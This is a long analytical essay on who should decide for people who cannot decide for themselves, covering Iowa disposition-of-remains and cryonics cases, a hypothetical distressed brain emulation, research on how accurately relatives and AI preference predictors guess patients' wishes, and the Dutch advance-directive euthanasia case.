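In Iowa, a dead person's wishes often do not outrank her family's, although the appeal might suggest otherwise. In *In the Matter of the Estate of Mary Florence Whalen*, Waterman (2013) wrote for the state's Supreme Court, which held that Flo Whalen's husband could bury her in Iowa, although she had asked to be buried in Billings, Montana. She had lived in Billings for 51 years and raised ten children there. She bought a burial plot in the city, gave burial directions in her will, and wrote to her whole family about her wishes two months before she died. She and her husband had separated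 in 1996 but had never divorced or obtained a legal separation.

Flo could have named her sister as her designee under the Final Disposition Act, but the Act forbids directions in a declaration and leaves the decision to the designee. Nine days before her death, Flo asked a funeral director about her burial. He did not know about the Act and told her that her husband would have the final say and that she could do nothing to change it.

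Two justices dissented, arguing that the legislature had meant the list only for people who leave no directions. Farmer (2015), in *Don't Die in Iowa*, also argued that the legislature had not intended the court's result, and proposed changes to the Act. But the majority had good evidence for its reading, because the bill that created the list also repealed a rule that had required relatives to "faithfully carry out" a dead person's written directions. Waterman cites laws in Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Montana and New Mexico that do give effect to such directions.

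Waterman distinguished Orville's case in a footnote, because Orville had made an anatomical gift and Flo had not. The later decision still weakens one of Mansfield's supporting arguments, that Orville's papers would have given Alcor control under the Final Disposition Act if he had signed them after July 2008. Under the Act, a designee must be a competent adult, which a foundation is not, and the declaration must accompany a health-care power of attorney. Probably only the gift statute protected Orville's wishes from his family.

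### Authority over a patient and authority over remains

Darlene's authority as Orville's guardian came with duties to him and ended when he died. Two days later she and David were acting as next of kin, and Iowa law did not require them to consider what he had wanted unless he had made a valid gift.

A living patient's proxy has to follow her wishes or, if those are unknown, her interests, because a bad decision can hurt her. The law can give relatives more freedom over a dead body because nobody is left to suffer from their choice. Relatives also have to act fast. An Iowa designee has at most 24 hours after hearing of the death to make arrangements. Pausing an emulation would remove that urgency.

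The law on proxies assumes a living patient, but Ruth has a death certificate. The law on remains assumes that nothing of the dead person can still feel, so it was not written for a case in which an emulation of her brain is running. If an Iowa court treated the emulation as part of Ruth's remains, her husband would control it and could disregard both her signed form and the emulation's distress.

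The gift statute would help only with the scan itself. Ruth's consent to the scan could probably count as a gift of her brain for research, so neither her husband nor her brother could have prevented it. But the recipient's rights cover the donated brain, which the scan destroyed, and it is not obvious why they should extend to software, which is not tissue. If a court did extend them, the laboratory would have more authority than anyone else. That would protect Ruth poorly, because Alcor and Orville wanted the same thing, whereas the laboratory wants to modify an emulation whose donor wrote "do not keep me running".

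### Inheritance and the cost of upkeep

Orville had no will, wife or children, so his brother and sister probably stood to inherit, and a refund would have enlarged the estate. The record does not show that they buried him for the money. They had opposed the plan while he was alive, and in court they argued that Alcor could keep the money instead of having the body. Mansfield relied on what they knew and did not find that they acted for gain. Still, they may have had a financial interest in the decision, and nobody outside the family had a chance to question it.

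Another Alcor member, Mary Robbins of Colorado Springs, had arranged to fund her preservation with a $50,000 annuity. According to Alcor (2010), she signed a form changing the beneficiary two days before she died, when her mental state was questionable. ABC News' *Fate of Grandmother's Frozen Head Now in Colorado Court* (2010) reported that her children were contesting the document that gave Alcor the right to freeze her head. A probate court ruled that the new form had not cancelled her donation. Two days later the family released her remains, and Alcor gave up any claim to the annuity. The annuity was part of the settlement, and Alcor had as much reason as the relatives to care who received it, although its lawyer said the case "was never about money".

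Even relatives who want to preserve someone may be unable to keep paying for storage. In the early years of cryonics, families paid for it themselves. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* reports that they typically stopped paying after a year or two. The Cryonics Society of California collapsed, and all but one of the bodies in its care thawed. Later organisations, including Alcor, asked for enough money in advance to pay for storage indefinitely.

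Advance payment would suit a paused emulation, which needs only storage and maintenance. Running one would cost far more than most families could keep paying. If Ruth's husband had to make monthly payments to keep the emulation, its survival might depend on what he could afford rather than on his judgment.

Ruth could have left a fund for this purpose, but its terms would create new conflicts. Her brother would gain from an early deletion if he received whatever was left when the emulation ended, and a laboratory that earned a profit for each month of running time would gain from keeping a distressed emulation going. Ruth could have avoided much of this by leaving any remaining money to an unconnected charity and giving the laboratory the same profit whether the emulation was running or paused.

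A financial interest should not automatically rule out a relative, because the people who know someone best are often her heirs. It is a good reason, though, to make the relative disclose what he stands to gain and to require approval from someone with no such interest before a deletion.

### Three ways to classify Ruth's emulation

A legislature could treat the emulation as Ruth herself. Her family ties would then continue, and her husband would probably decide for her, since most American states put the spouse first among the relatives who may act for a patient who has appointed nobody. As her proxy, he would have to start from what Ruth wanted, and he could not keep the emulation running just because he missed her. Her form counts against keeping it running, though it may leave room for a pause or a treatment. Her brother would have no veto, but he could ask a court to review a decision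 that ignored the form.

Ruth's legal death ended her marriage and passed her property to her heirs. If the emulation is Ruth, her heirs might have to give the property back, so anyone who inherited from her would have a reason to deny that the emulation is Ruth. Her husband could lose his own inheritance if he succeeded in having it recognized as her. Legislators could avoid this by counting the emulation as Ruth only for decisions about its care, although they would still have to say what happens if her husband has remarried.

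If the law treated the emulation as a new person, it would legally have no husband or brother. A court or public body would have to appoint someone to decide for it, and Ruth's form would count only as evidence. Ruth's husband and brother could both apply. The husband could point out that the emulation recognises his voice, and the brother could say that he is the one defending what Ruth wrote. The court or public body might prefer a stranger, since both men have already made up their minds.

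Alcor suggests that a person reconstructed from badly preserved remains might be "more like a child of the original person". Ruth's emulation comes from a deliberate scan and presumably keeps more of her than such a reconstruction would, but badly set parameters could make the comparison fit. Her brother would then be something like an uncle to the emulation, and her husband something like a stepfather. A court might listen to both, but neither would have an automatic right to decide.

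The remaining option is to treat the emulation as property, as would probably happen under statutes that deny legal personhood to AI. If the laboratory owned the software as well as the hardware, it could make the modification without asking either man. If the software belonged to Ruth's estate, the decision would fall to her executor, whose duties are to creditors and heirs. An emulation with large running costs and no resale value would look like a liability to the executor. Her husband might inherit it, but he would still need the laboratory to run it. Her brother would have no say unless he was the executor or an heir.

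Legislators could restrict what owners do, as animal cruelty laws do. Those laws usually let an owner have a healthy animal killed painlessly, so a similar law for emulations might forbid prolonged distress but allow deletion. Orville's siblings buried him within two days, and a court could still order them to help undo the burial. If the laboratory deleted Ruth's emulation that quickly, a court could punish the laboratory or award damages but could not restore the emulation.

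## How accurately relatives predict a person's wishes, and whether a model or a copy could do better

If the law counted Ruth's emulation as Ruth, her husband would have to choose what she would have chosen. Researchers have often tested whether relatives can do this for living patients. Relatives are right more often than not, but they are wrong too often to justify deleting an emulation on a relative's word alone.

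### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler searched for every published study of how well proxies predict patients' choices and found 16 (*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 2006). In these studies, patients imagined being unable to decide for themselves and said which treatments they would want, and each patient's proxy tried to guess the answers. In one scenario, a patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and could not breathe without a machine, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies guessed correctly about 68% of the time (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, 2007).

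Proxies whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin who would have decided under state law. Proxies who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found doctors less accurate than relatives.

Individual studies are more mixed on whether discussion helps proxies predict a patient's wishes. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies in which proxies' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-proxy pairs, the odds of a correct guess were nearly twice as high when the two had discussed end-of-life care in detail. In a 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made proxies less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong. Seeing a condition may help more than talking about it. In a trial with only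 14 pairs, every proxy who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia guessed correctly, compared with a third of those who heard a description. Ruth and her husband could not have prepared this way, because nobody had an impaired emulation to show them.

All these figures come from imagined situations, because researchers cannot ask a patient what she wants once she can no longer say. Later researchers have mostly used the same method because they lack a better one. Relatives making real decisions may do worse, because they are under stress and often grieving. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to save or sustain life, whereas Ruth's family must judge what an impaired existence would be worth to her. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, a small study, proxies were less accurate when the outcome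 was life with cognitive impairment than when it was death.

### Research decisions and the pull of one's own wishes

Relatives find it harder to predict whether someone would join a medical study. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in another paper called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 emergency patients in Michigan who had come in for something other than a stroke, and the person each patient named as proxy. Both imagined that the patient had just had a stroke. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the score for always guessing the patients' most common answer.

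| Decision | Proxy matched the patient | Most common answer matched the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a conventional trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% |

Predicting that each patient would give the most common answer was always more accurate than relying on the proxies, although nobody would know that answer without a survey. The proxies were fairly confident, rating their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10 on average. When they wrongly predicted a patient's choice about the conventional trial, they usually refused on behalf of someone who wanted to take part. Relatives also make the opposite mistake. Bryant and colleagues cite a study of intensive care research in which relatives consented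 against the patient's wishes in 16% of cases for a low-risk study and 20.3% for a high-risk one.

Proxies err partly because they fill gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences, as some earlier studies of research decisions found. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, suggest that even a correct guess may come from a shared background instead of knowledge of the patient. A husband who agrees with his wife about most things will often predict her wishes correctly by describing his own. He will be wrong where they differed, and he may feel just as certain.

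### How much accuracy matters to people

Some people would accept a proxy's mistake, or would not regard it as one. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 503 people aged 50 or over about four imagined dementia studies, ranging from a lumbar puncture to experimental gene transfer into the brain. Respondents said whether they would want to take part after losing capacity, and whether a close relative could overrule that answer. Depending on the study, 57% to 71% would give the relative some or complete leeway. Among those who did not want to take part, 36% to 43% would let a relative enrol them anyway.

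A day of expert talks and group discussion either left this willingness unchanged or increased it, so it probably does not come from ignorance. People who granted leeway mostly said that the relative might have better information when the time came. Those who refused tended to see any departure from their wishes as a violation of their right to decide. Only 9% to 16% chose "complete" leeway, and Kim and colleagues did not define "some". All four questions were about joining a study, so we cannot infer from the answers that people would let a relative decide to end their life.

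The survey also suggests that proxies do more than project their own wishes. For every study, respondents were more willing to volunteer themselves than to enrol a loved one, so they seem to have been more protective of the other person.

Ruth could have written on her consent form how far her husband might depart from her instructions, but she did not. Giving him leeway would have settled only part of the problem, because a proxy who may choose freely still needs a reason to choose one course over another.

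### Which mistake is worse

Johansson and Broström (2016), in *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, ask which way a proxy should lean when she cannot tell whether a person would have agreed to join research that offers its subjects no benefit. She may enrol someone who would have refused or exclude someone who would have agreed. Both mistakes go against the person's wishes, but Johansson and Broström argue that wrongly enrolling someone carries three further risks.

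The first is harm and burden. Even a blood test in a study hurts a little without benefiting the subject, and someone left out of the study loses nothing. Continuing to run Ruth's emulation is partly like enrolling a patient, because it will go on having periods of distress, although it may also enjoy its calmer hours. Deleting it is not at all like leaving a patient out, because the emulation would lose whatever good its future held. Pausing it comes much closer, since the emulation would feel nothing and lose only time.

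Enrolling someone in research may also use them merely as a means to other people's ends. Philosophers disagree about what counts as this, but a researcher plainly does not use somebody she leaves alone. The laboratory would risk using the emulation if it kept it running for data, as would the husband if he kept it running for company. Deleting it to free a data centre would sacrifice it to someone else's convenience, though that is not exactly using it. Pausing the emulation avoids both using and sacrificing it, unless the laboratory treats the stored emulation as material for later experiments.

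Their third point is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent, while no convention gives anyone a right to be a research subject. This imbalance disappears once deletion is an option. If the emulation has human rights, wrongful deletion would violate its right to life, and wrongful continuation might violate a right to refuse treatment. A pause with a review date would postpone the choice between these violations.

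Johansson and Broström conclude that a proxy should generally refuse enrolment if there is a significant risk that she has misjudged the person's wishes. Their reasoning depends on refusal being nearly harmless, so it supports pausing the emulation rather than deleting it, even though deletion would also take it out of the laboratory's hands.

They also say that a proxy who weighed society's interests against the subject's would become a "one-person ethical review board", and that the subject would then need a true proxy. So a proxy for Ruth's emulation could not consent merely because data from the emulation might spare later emulations the same distress.

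### How sure a proxy would have to be

Johansson and Broström don't specify a required level of certainty, but an illustrative calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the proxy can only delete the emulation or continue it for another year, and that a choice Ruth would have agreed with causes no loss. Let p be the probability that she would want deletion, D the loss from wrongly deleting the emulation, and C the loss from wrongly continuing it.

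Deletion is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × D. Continuation is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × C. Deletion is the better choice only if

p / (1 − p) > D / C.

If p is 0.68, the left side is 0.68 / 0.32, or 2.125. A proxy who is 68% sure should therefore choose deletion only if wrongful deletion is less than 2.125 times as bad as a wrongful year of running. If it is ten times as bad, she has to be more than 91% sure. The ratio is probably high, because a proxy who keeps the emulation running by mistake can still delete it later. Very severe distress would lower the ratio.

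A pause changes the comparison because it is a fairly small mistake whichever way Ruth's wishes lay. The losses in this table are invented.

| Choice | Loss if Ruth would want deletion | Loss if Ruth would want continuation | Expected loss at p = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 30 | 9.6 |
| Continue | 10 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Pause | 1 | 4 | 1.96 |

On these numbers, deletion beats a pause only if p is above about 96%, and continuation beats it only if p is below about 31%. Between those limits a pause is better than either, so the proxy does not need to know which relative is right. But the result depends on how much harm waiting would do. If Ruth's husband had only months to live, an emulation that wanted to continue might lose its last chance to be with him during a pause. Raising the loss for that case from 4 to 20 would bring the pause's expected loss to 7.08, slightly worse than continuing.

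However, 68% is an average over many patients, relatives and questions, so a proxy should not simply put it into the formula. The chance that one relative is right about one decision can be much higher or lower, and it depends partly on which answer the relative gives. Proxies in the Michigan study matched the patient 87% of the time on the clot-removal procedure, but mainly because both usually refused it. Of the eleven proxies who said the patient would want the procedure, only two were right. Similarly, if few donors would want deletion, a relative who reports that wish could easily be wrong, even if relatives are usually right.

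Evidence about Ruth herself should therefore count for more than any average. Her form makes it more likely that she would want the emulation stopped. Her husband's contrary opinion makes it less likely, especially if he can point to things she said or did.

### Predicting wishes from other people's answers

In the Michigan study, the most common answer predicted patients' wishes better than their proxies did, so a computer might be able to do the proxies' job. In a 2007 paper, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a very simple prediction rule based on surveys of Americans in general. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. When a scenario gave no numbers, they based the prediction on whether it described the prognosis in positive or negative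 terms.

The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both scores are above the review's 68%, probably because the comparison used easier scenarios. The rule matched relatives without using any information about the individual patients, but for the same reason it was wrong about everyone with unusual views. Shalowitz and colleagues expected data on age, religion and other characteristics to improve the rule. They suggested that doctors could show its prediction to relatives, use it instead of relatives, or let people choose in advance between the prediction and their relatives.

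For Ruth's emulation, the rule's prediction would depend on a forecast of whether future technology could repair its memory, because the laboratory's modification is meant to relieve its distress, not its confusion. The rule would predict that Ruth would want the emulation to continue if the chance of a later repair were even 1%, and that she would not if repair were impossible. But the surveys behind the rule asked about hospital patients, and people might answer differently about emulations.

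### A language model trained on one person

Critics of such rules object that respecting a patient requires attending to her own values, not those of people like her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal meant to answer this objection, the "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4. Developers would further train an existing large language model on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires and interviews about her values. Once she had lost capacity, doctors or relatives would describe the situation, and the model would output the treatment she would probably have preferred. It could also give a reason, for example that she once wrote in an email that she would never want to live like a friend's father after his stroke.

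Nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 of this kind when the paper appeared. Another team had built a related prototype with different machine-learning methods and reported accuracy of up to 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Two of the prototype's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 proposal.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study that built simulated versions of 1,052 people from interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation at that level would match 68% of them, not 85%. The survey covered general social attitudes, not medical decisions.

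Some critics think that a language model is too sensitive to the wording of a question. Others fear that it will repeat the most common opinion in its original training data, which would in effect make it a version of the majority rule. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test for both faults and that relatives are sensitive to wording too. This is a fair reply, but they acknowledge that testing has a limit. Researchers can compare predictions with what people say while they have capacity, but usually cannot confirm a prediction for a patient who has lost it.

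Another objection is that the model would not understand the person's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it only has to supply information, and that humans can judge any reasons it gives. An old email cited by the model would be useful because the family could check it. An explanation with no document behind it would be much less useful, since a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

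Families might also defer to the machine, or feel that they must justify disagreeing with it. Earp and colleagues would make its use optional, start with small studies and leave people responsible for the decision. One of their reviewers still thought that an optional tool could put pressure on relatives. Earp and colleagues are defending their own idea, and one of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

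For Ruth's family, the best use of a P4 might be to show when relatives are mistaking their own wishes for hers. If it predicted that she would choose calm over memory and cited three letters, her husband would have to explain why he disagreed. The prediction could not show what the emulation wants now. If the laboratory trained the model and wrote the questions, a party with a stake in the decision would be preparing the evidence.

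### Digital brain twins and what better data can settle

A P4 models a person's preferences, while a digital brain twin would model her brain. *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?* (Comerci and colleagues, 2026) considers such twins for patients who open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors often misdiagnose this condition. In one study of 40 patients, 43% had the wrong diagnosis. Nobody has yet built a twin for these patients, but it would combine scans and other data from the patient with data from similar patients, and update as her brain changed. Doctors might use it to check the diagnosis, estimate her chance of recovery and try out drugs without risk to her.

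The paper mainly argues that such a twin would reduce uncertainty about medical facts without settling what a proxy should do. In its example, a woman's religion regards withdrawing artificial nutrition as killing, and her husband is ready to respect that belief. A twin then predicts that she will never recover and that she is in constant pain. The husband now knows more but finds the choice harder, because he has to weigh her faith against her suffering.

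Better data would not remove proxies' biases either. Comerci and colleagues describe a bias towards leaving things as they are, which can keep treatment going even when a patient would have refused it. They also warn that people without disabilities tend to underestimate how good disabled people consider their lives to be. For Ruth's emulation, the first bias would favour her husband's wish to continue, and the second would favour her brother's wish to delete.

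The laboratory can inspect any part of the emulation while it runs, which is better than having a twin. It might find that one badly set parameter causes most of the distress. A repair that left the memories unchanged would then end much of the dispute. If no such repair exists, the laboratory can only measure the trade-off between calm and memory more precisely.

Comerci and colleagues point out that doctors could run any number of tests on a twin with no consequences for the patient. But a twin detailed enough to reproduce her pain might feel pain itself, and would then be an emulation that needs its own proxy. They recommend making twins only as complex as the task requires, which would also be a sensible precaution against causing such pain.

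### Asking the donor, another copy or a saved state

An emulation could have three deciders that a hospital patient does not have: its living donor, a less impaired copy and an earlier saved state of itself.

A donor could survive to decide for her emulation only if the scanning method left her brain intact. At the moment of the scan, she would share every memory and value that the emulation was meant to copy, so projecting her own wishes onto it would be the right method rather than an error. That method would become less reliable over time. After a year, she might have remarried or become religious, while the emulation might have spent months in confusion that she never experienced. Like other healthy people, she might also underestimate what an impaired life is worth to whoever is living it.

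The donor's interests would also diverge from the emulation's. The emulation might hold secrets she does not want anyone to read, cost her money or embarrass her. She could also misjudge risks to it while meaning well. Kim and colleagues found that people volunteer themselves for research more readily than they volunteer others, so a donor who thinks of the emulation as herself may accept risks for it that she would never accept for her sister, even though she would feel none of the resulting pain. She is probably the best source on the values they once shared, but someone else should approve any deletion or risky modification she wants.

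A less impaired copy would know what it is like to live as an emulation. If the laboratory built two emulations from one scan with different settings, and the second could understand the choice, it might recognise a memory in the first one's fragments of speech that meant nothing to the family. But the second would not have lived through the first one's distress unless it had branched off afterwards, and the settings that made it lucid might also have made it more cheerful or more cautious than the donor. The two might also compete for the same computers, and the second would depend on the laboratory for its existence, which would make it harder for it to oppose the laboratory's plan.

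Consulting several copies might not provide independent opinions. Ten copies with the same scanning errors would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. The laboratory could also keep changing the settings until one copy agreed with it, a problem that repeated capacity tests share.

An earlier saved state would help if an emulation once had the capacity to decide and then deteriorated. The laboratory could restore the state from before the decline, explain what had happened and ask what should be done. The restored copy would be like an advance directive that could answer questions. It would know the emulation's life up to the save, including what living as an emulation was like, which neither the donor nor her relatives would know from the inside, but it would not know what the later emulation had come to enjoy or fear.

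The restored state would also have a conflict of interest. If only one of the two could be run, the restored state could save itself by advising that the later emulation be deleted. The family might be glad to have the healthy one back and stop asking what was best for the other. To reduce the restored state's conflict of interest, whoever arranged the consultation could guarantee beforehand that its future would not depend on its answer.

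### Whether creating a copy to consult is itself a harm

Asking a copy that is already running is much like asking a sibling. Making a new copy for this purpose is more troubling. It could be as confused and distressed as the first emulation, leaving the laboratory with a second patient and no answer. If it were lucid, it would learn that it had been made to help decide whether another version of itself should die.

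Somebody would then have to decide what happened to the new copy. Deleting it after the interview would end a conscious being that could decide for itself and might object. Pausing it would be less drastic but would still need its agreement. The laboratory would also have made the copy for another's benefit, which is the kind of use that worries Johansson and Broström. The copy could not have consented to this beforehand.

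There is some case for making the copy. It might be glad of its life if the laboratory kept it running, and it might willingly help an emulation that shared its past. Parents have sometimes had a child partly in the hope of saving a sick sibling, and have loved the child for its own sake. But those parents expect to raise the child, while a laboratory that wants an hour of advice has not committed to keeping the copy running.

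The asymmetry between mistakes seems to apply more strongly here than in research. Not creating the copy wrongs nobody, and a pause can protect the existing emulation in the meantime. Creating one may cause suffering and will certainly give the laboratory a new duty of care. The laboratory should therefore not make a copy merely to consult it. Waking a saved state resumes an existing life, so it is easier to justify, especially if that emulation agreed to it before the save. Even so, the laboratory should promise to keep the emulation running afterwards for as long as it wishes.

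### Predictions about Ruth's emulation

None of the three would be available for Ruth. She is dead, nobody has made a less impaired copy, and on the facts given her emulation has no lucid state to restore. The laboratory could try new settings on the scan and question whatever woke up, but that would mean making a copy in order to consult it.

Ruth's husband and brother would have to be heard as witnesses. Someone with no stake in the outcome should ask them separately what she said and did before asking what she would want. The husband should not get the benefit of the doubt merely because he was married to her. In a study that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, husbands correctly predicted their wives' wishes about treatment in Alzheimer's disease 59% of the time, while wives were right about their husbands 70% of the time. Ruth's form supports her brother's view, but he may be reading his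 own horror of confusion into it.

Suppose that, after hearing both men, an assessor estimated a 75% chance that Ruth would want the emulation deleted. Continuing to run it would then be hard to defend, but deleting it would be better only if wrongly deleting it were less than three times as bad as wrongly running it for another year. Pausing it would be safer than either. During the pause, the assessor could search Ruth's letters for her views on memory and comfort, and the laboratory could look for the cause of the distress without running the emulation.

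## The donor's earlier instructions and the Dutch dementia euthanasia case

Ruth's relatives can only report what they think she wanted, but she also left her own instruction. The best-known case testing how much such an instruction can authorise is Dutch. In April 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, acting on a written request the woman had made while she still had capacity. By then the woman no longer understood the word "euthanasia", and some of what she said contradicted her request.

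### What the woman wrote and what she said later

Ending a life on request is a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 the law has exempted doctors who meet six requirements. Among other things, the request must be voluntary and well considered, and the patient's suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one once the patient can no longer express her will. A doctor may act on a written request but is never obliged to.

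The woman signed her request in 2012, around the time doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, and added a clause about dementia. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *KEY POINTS*, an English summary of the case, she wanted euthanasia while she was "still to some degree decisionally competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she rewrote the clause to say that she wanted euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe" and trusted that she would receive it "at my request". In both versions she refused to live in an institution for people with dementia. Her mother had spent twelve years in one, and the woman wrote that this had traumatised her (quoted in Pijnakker, 2022, *In vertrouwen*).

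Her later statements conflicted. At home she often said she wanted to die, then added, "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia to her some months before her death, she thought it went too far. The doctor mentioned a nursing home, and she answered, "All right, maybe then." She moved into one in March 2016. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, quote the criminal court's description of her there. She said up to twenty times a day that she wished to die, and hammered on doors and windows until her hands hurt. Yet she several times told the home's doctor, Marinou Arends, when the subject of dying came up, that things were not that bad yet.

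Arends observed the woman over several weeks, and two independent doctors agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal requirements. On 22 April, with the family's knowledge, Arends dissolved a sedative in the woman's coffee. Nobody had told the woman that she was about to die, and Arends later explained that the woman would probably have refused the sedative. Arends injected a second dose, waited until the woman seemed unaware of her surroundings, and inserted a drip. The woman sat up when Arends began to give the first of the two final drugs, and the family held her while Arends quickly gave the rest.

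### Five rulings on one document

The five bodies that ruled on the case disagreed about how to read the document and about whether Arends should have tried to consult a patient who could not understand the question.

| Body | The written request | The doctor's conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review committee | Too unclear to replace a spoken request | She should have halted when the woman reacted | Requirements not met |
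| Regional disciplinary board | Ambiguous, so no basis for ending a life | She should have tried to discuss her plan with the woman | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Agreed with the regional board | At fault only to a limited extent | Warning |
| District Court of The Hague, 2019 | Clear in its context | Careful, including the use of a sedative | No criminal liability |
| Supreme Court, 2020 | Doctors may interpret it | The District Court had made no error | Criminal ruling upheld, warning set aside |

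The review committee thought the woman's document could be read either as a request for euthanasia or as a statement that she would ask for it when she felt ready. Because death is irreversible, the committee chose the second, narrower reading, under which she had never made the request.

The District Court replied that this reading would leave the document with no purpose. Buijsen, in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, reports the court's reasoning that she had not intended merely to announce a later request. She had repeatedly told her family and doctors that she wanted euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, which supported the court's view. But as Buijsen points out, nobody established why she added the words about her own timing. If she added them to keep control of the moment, Arends took that control from her.

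### What the Supreme Court held

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 21 April 2020, after its procurator general asked it to clarify the law. The court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* explained that doctors were uncertain because leading medical opinion seemed stricter than the Act. Its *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* makes clear that a ruling of this kind does not affect the parties, so Arends's warning formally stands.

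According to its summary of the judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held that a doctor should interpret a written request from its wording and any other circumstances that show what the patient intended. The patient must at least have requested euthanasia for a situation in which advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. Buijsen adds that if she has no serious physical illness, it must also be clear that she regarded advanced dementia itself as unbearable.

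The patient's current words and behaviour can still prevent euthanasia, but the Court gave them a limited role. They count if they show that her actual condition differs from the one she described, for example if she wrote about misery and now seems content. A refusal carries less weight, because once a patient can no longer form a will, a doctor need not automatically treat "I don't want to die" as withdrawing the earlier request. Pijnakker notes that the Court still expects the doctor to try to communicate with her about her situation, unless this is clearly impossible.

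The Court also accepted that a doctor who foresees irrational or unpredictable behaviour may have reason to give medication beforehand. This could spare a patient terror at the sight of a needle, but it also removes the last chance to notice a sign that she is not suffering as she had feared. The review committee also argued that someone who cannot understand euthanasia may still be able to refuse a needle, and this point still matters after the ruling. An expert told the District Court that the woman's movements were reflexes that never reached her consciousness, and the judges believed this, although Arends had not considered at the time whether they were reflexes.

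Buijsen thinks the Court may have reached the right result but failed to show that it was right. The judges relied on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier and never mentioned human rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that allows euthanasia must protect people who cannot choose death freely and with understanding. It must also make sure that people who can choose are able to use that right in practice, and a written directive brings these two duties into conflict.

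### Dutch practice since the ruling

In November 2020 the review committees changed the code they use to judge cases, though the Act itself did not change. DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) described this as relaxing the guidance. NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) reported that a directive would now remain valid even when the patient no longer knew what she was saying. The new code calls a final conversation with such a patient pointless and allows a sedative if the doctor expects agitation. Under the official amendment, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, contrary signs from when the patient could still express her will can count as a withdrawal of the directive.

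Few doctors have used the extra latitude. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, only 14 of them based on a written directive. The committees' annual reports record two cases a year in advanced dementia from 2018 to 2020, then six in each of the next two years. These figures cover only completed cases, so they do not show how many patients had written a directive that no doctor would follow. Reluctance is certainly common among doctors. Before the trial, 220 of them announced in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on a patient who was unaware of it.

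### Margo and the authority of an earlier self

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited and written about. She painted much the same picture over and over, turned the pages of mystery novels without following them, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that, years earlier, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, or even asking someone to end her life. He argues that respecting her autonomy would require following it.

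Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. He prefers this to the view that it matters because people usually know best what is good for them. That view would give an old directive little authority, because Margo had no experience of dementia when she signed. On Dworkin's view, autonomy protects critical interests, which concern a life as a whole. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so her last competent decision stands, an idea he calls "precedent autonomy". He accepts that people might find it unthinkable to let a happy woman die, but says that if they saved her for that reason, they would be overriding her autonomy.

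Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending. She also argues that people who sign directives may know little about the condition they are trying to avoid, and that once they have it they can't use their experience to revise their instructions. She would give priority to how Margo's life is going for her now, and she thinks the state may properly protect a patient who is content.

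Dutch law falls between these two positions because it requires both an earlier request and present suffering. A doctor therefore could not lawfully end the life of a contented Margo. Asscher and van de Vathorst think this is too restrictive. They argue that someone who writes a directive may have pictured herself happily watching children's television and hated the idea, and that her directive should then be decisive. Dworkin's reasoning supports the same conclusion.

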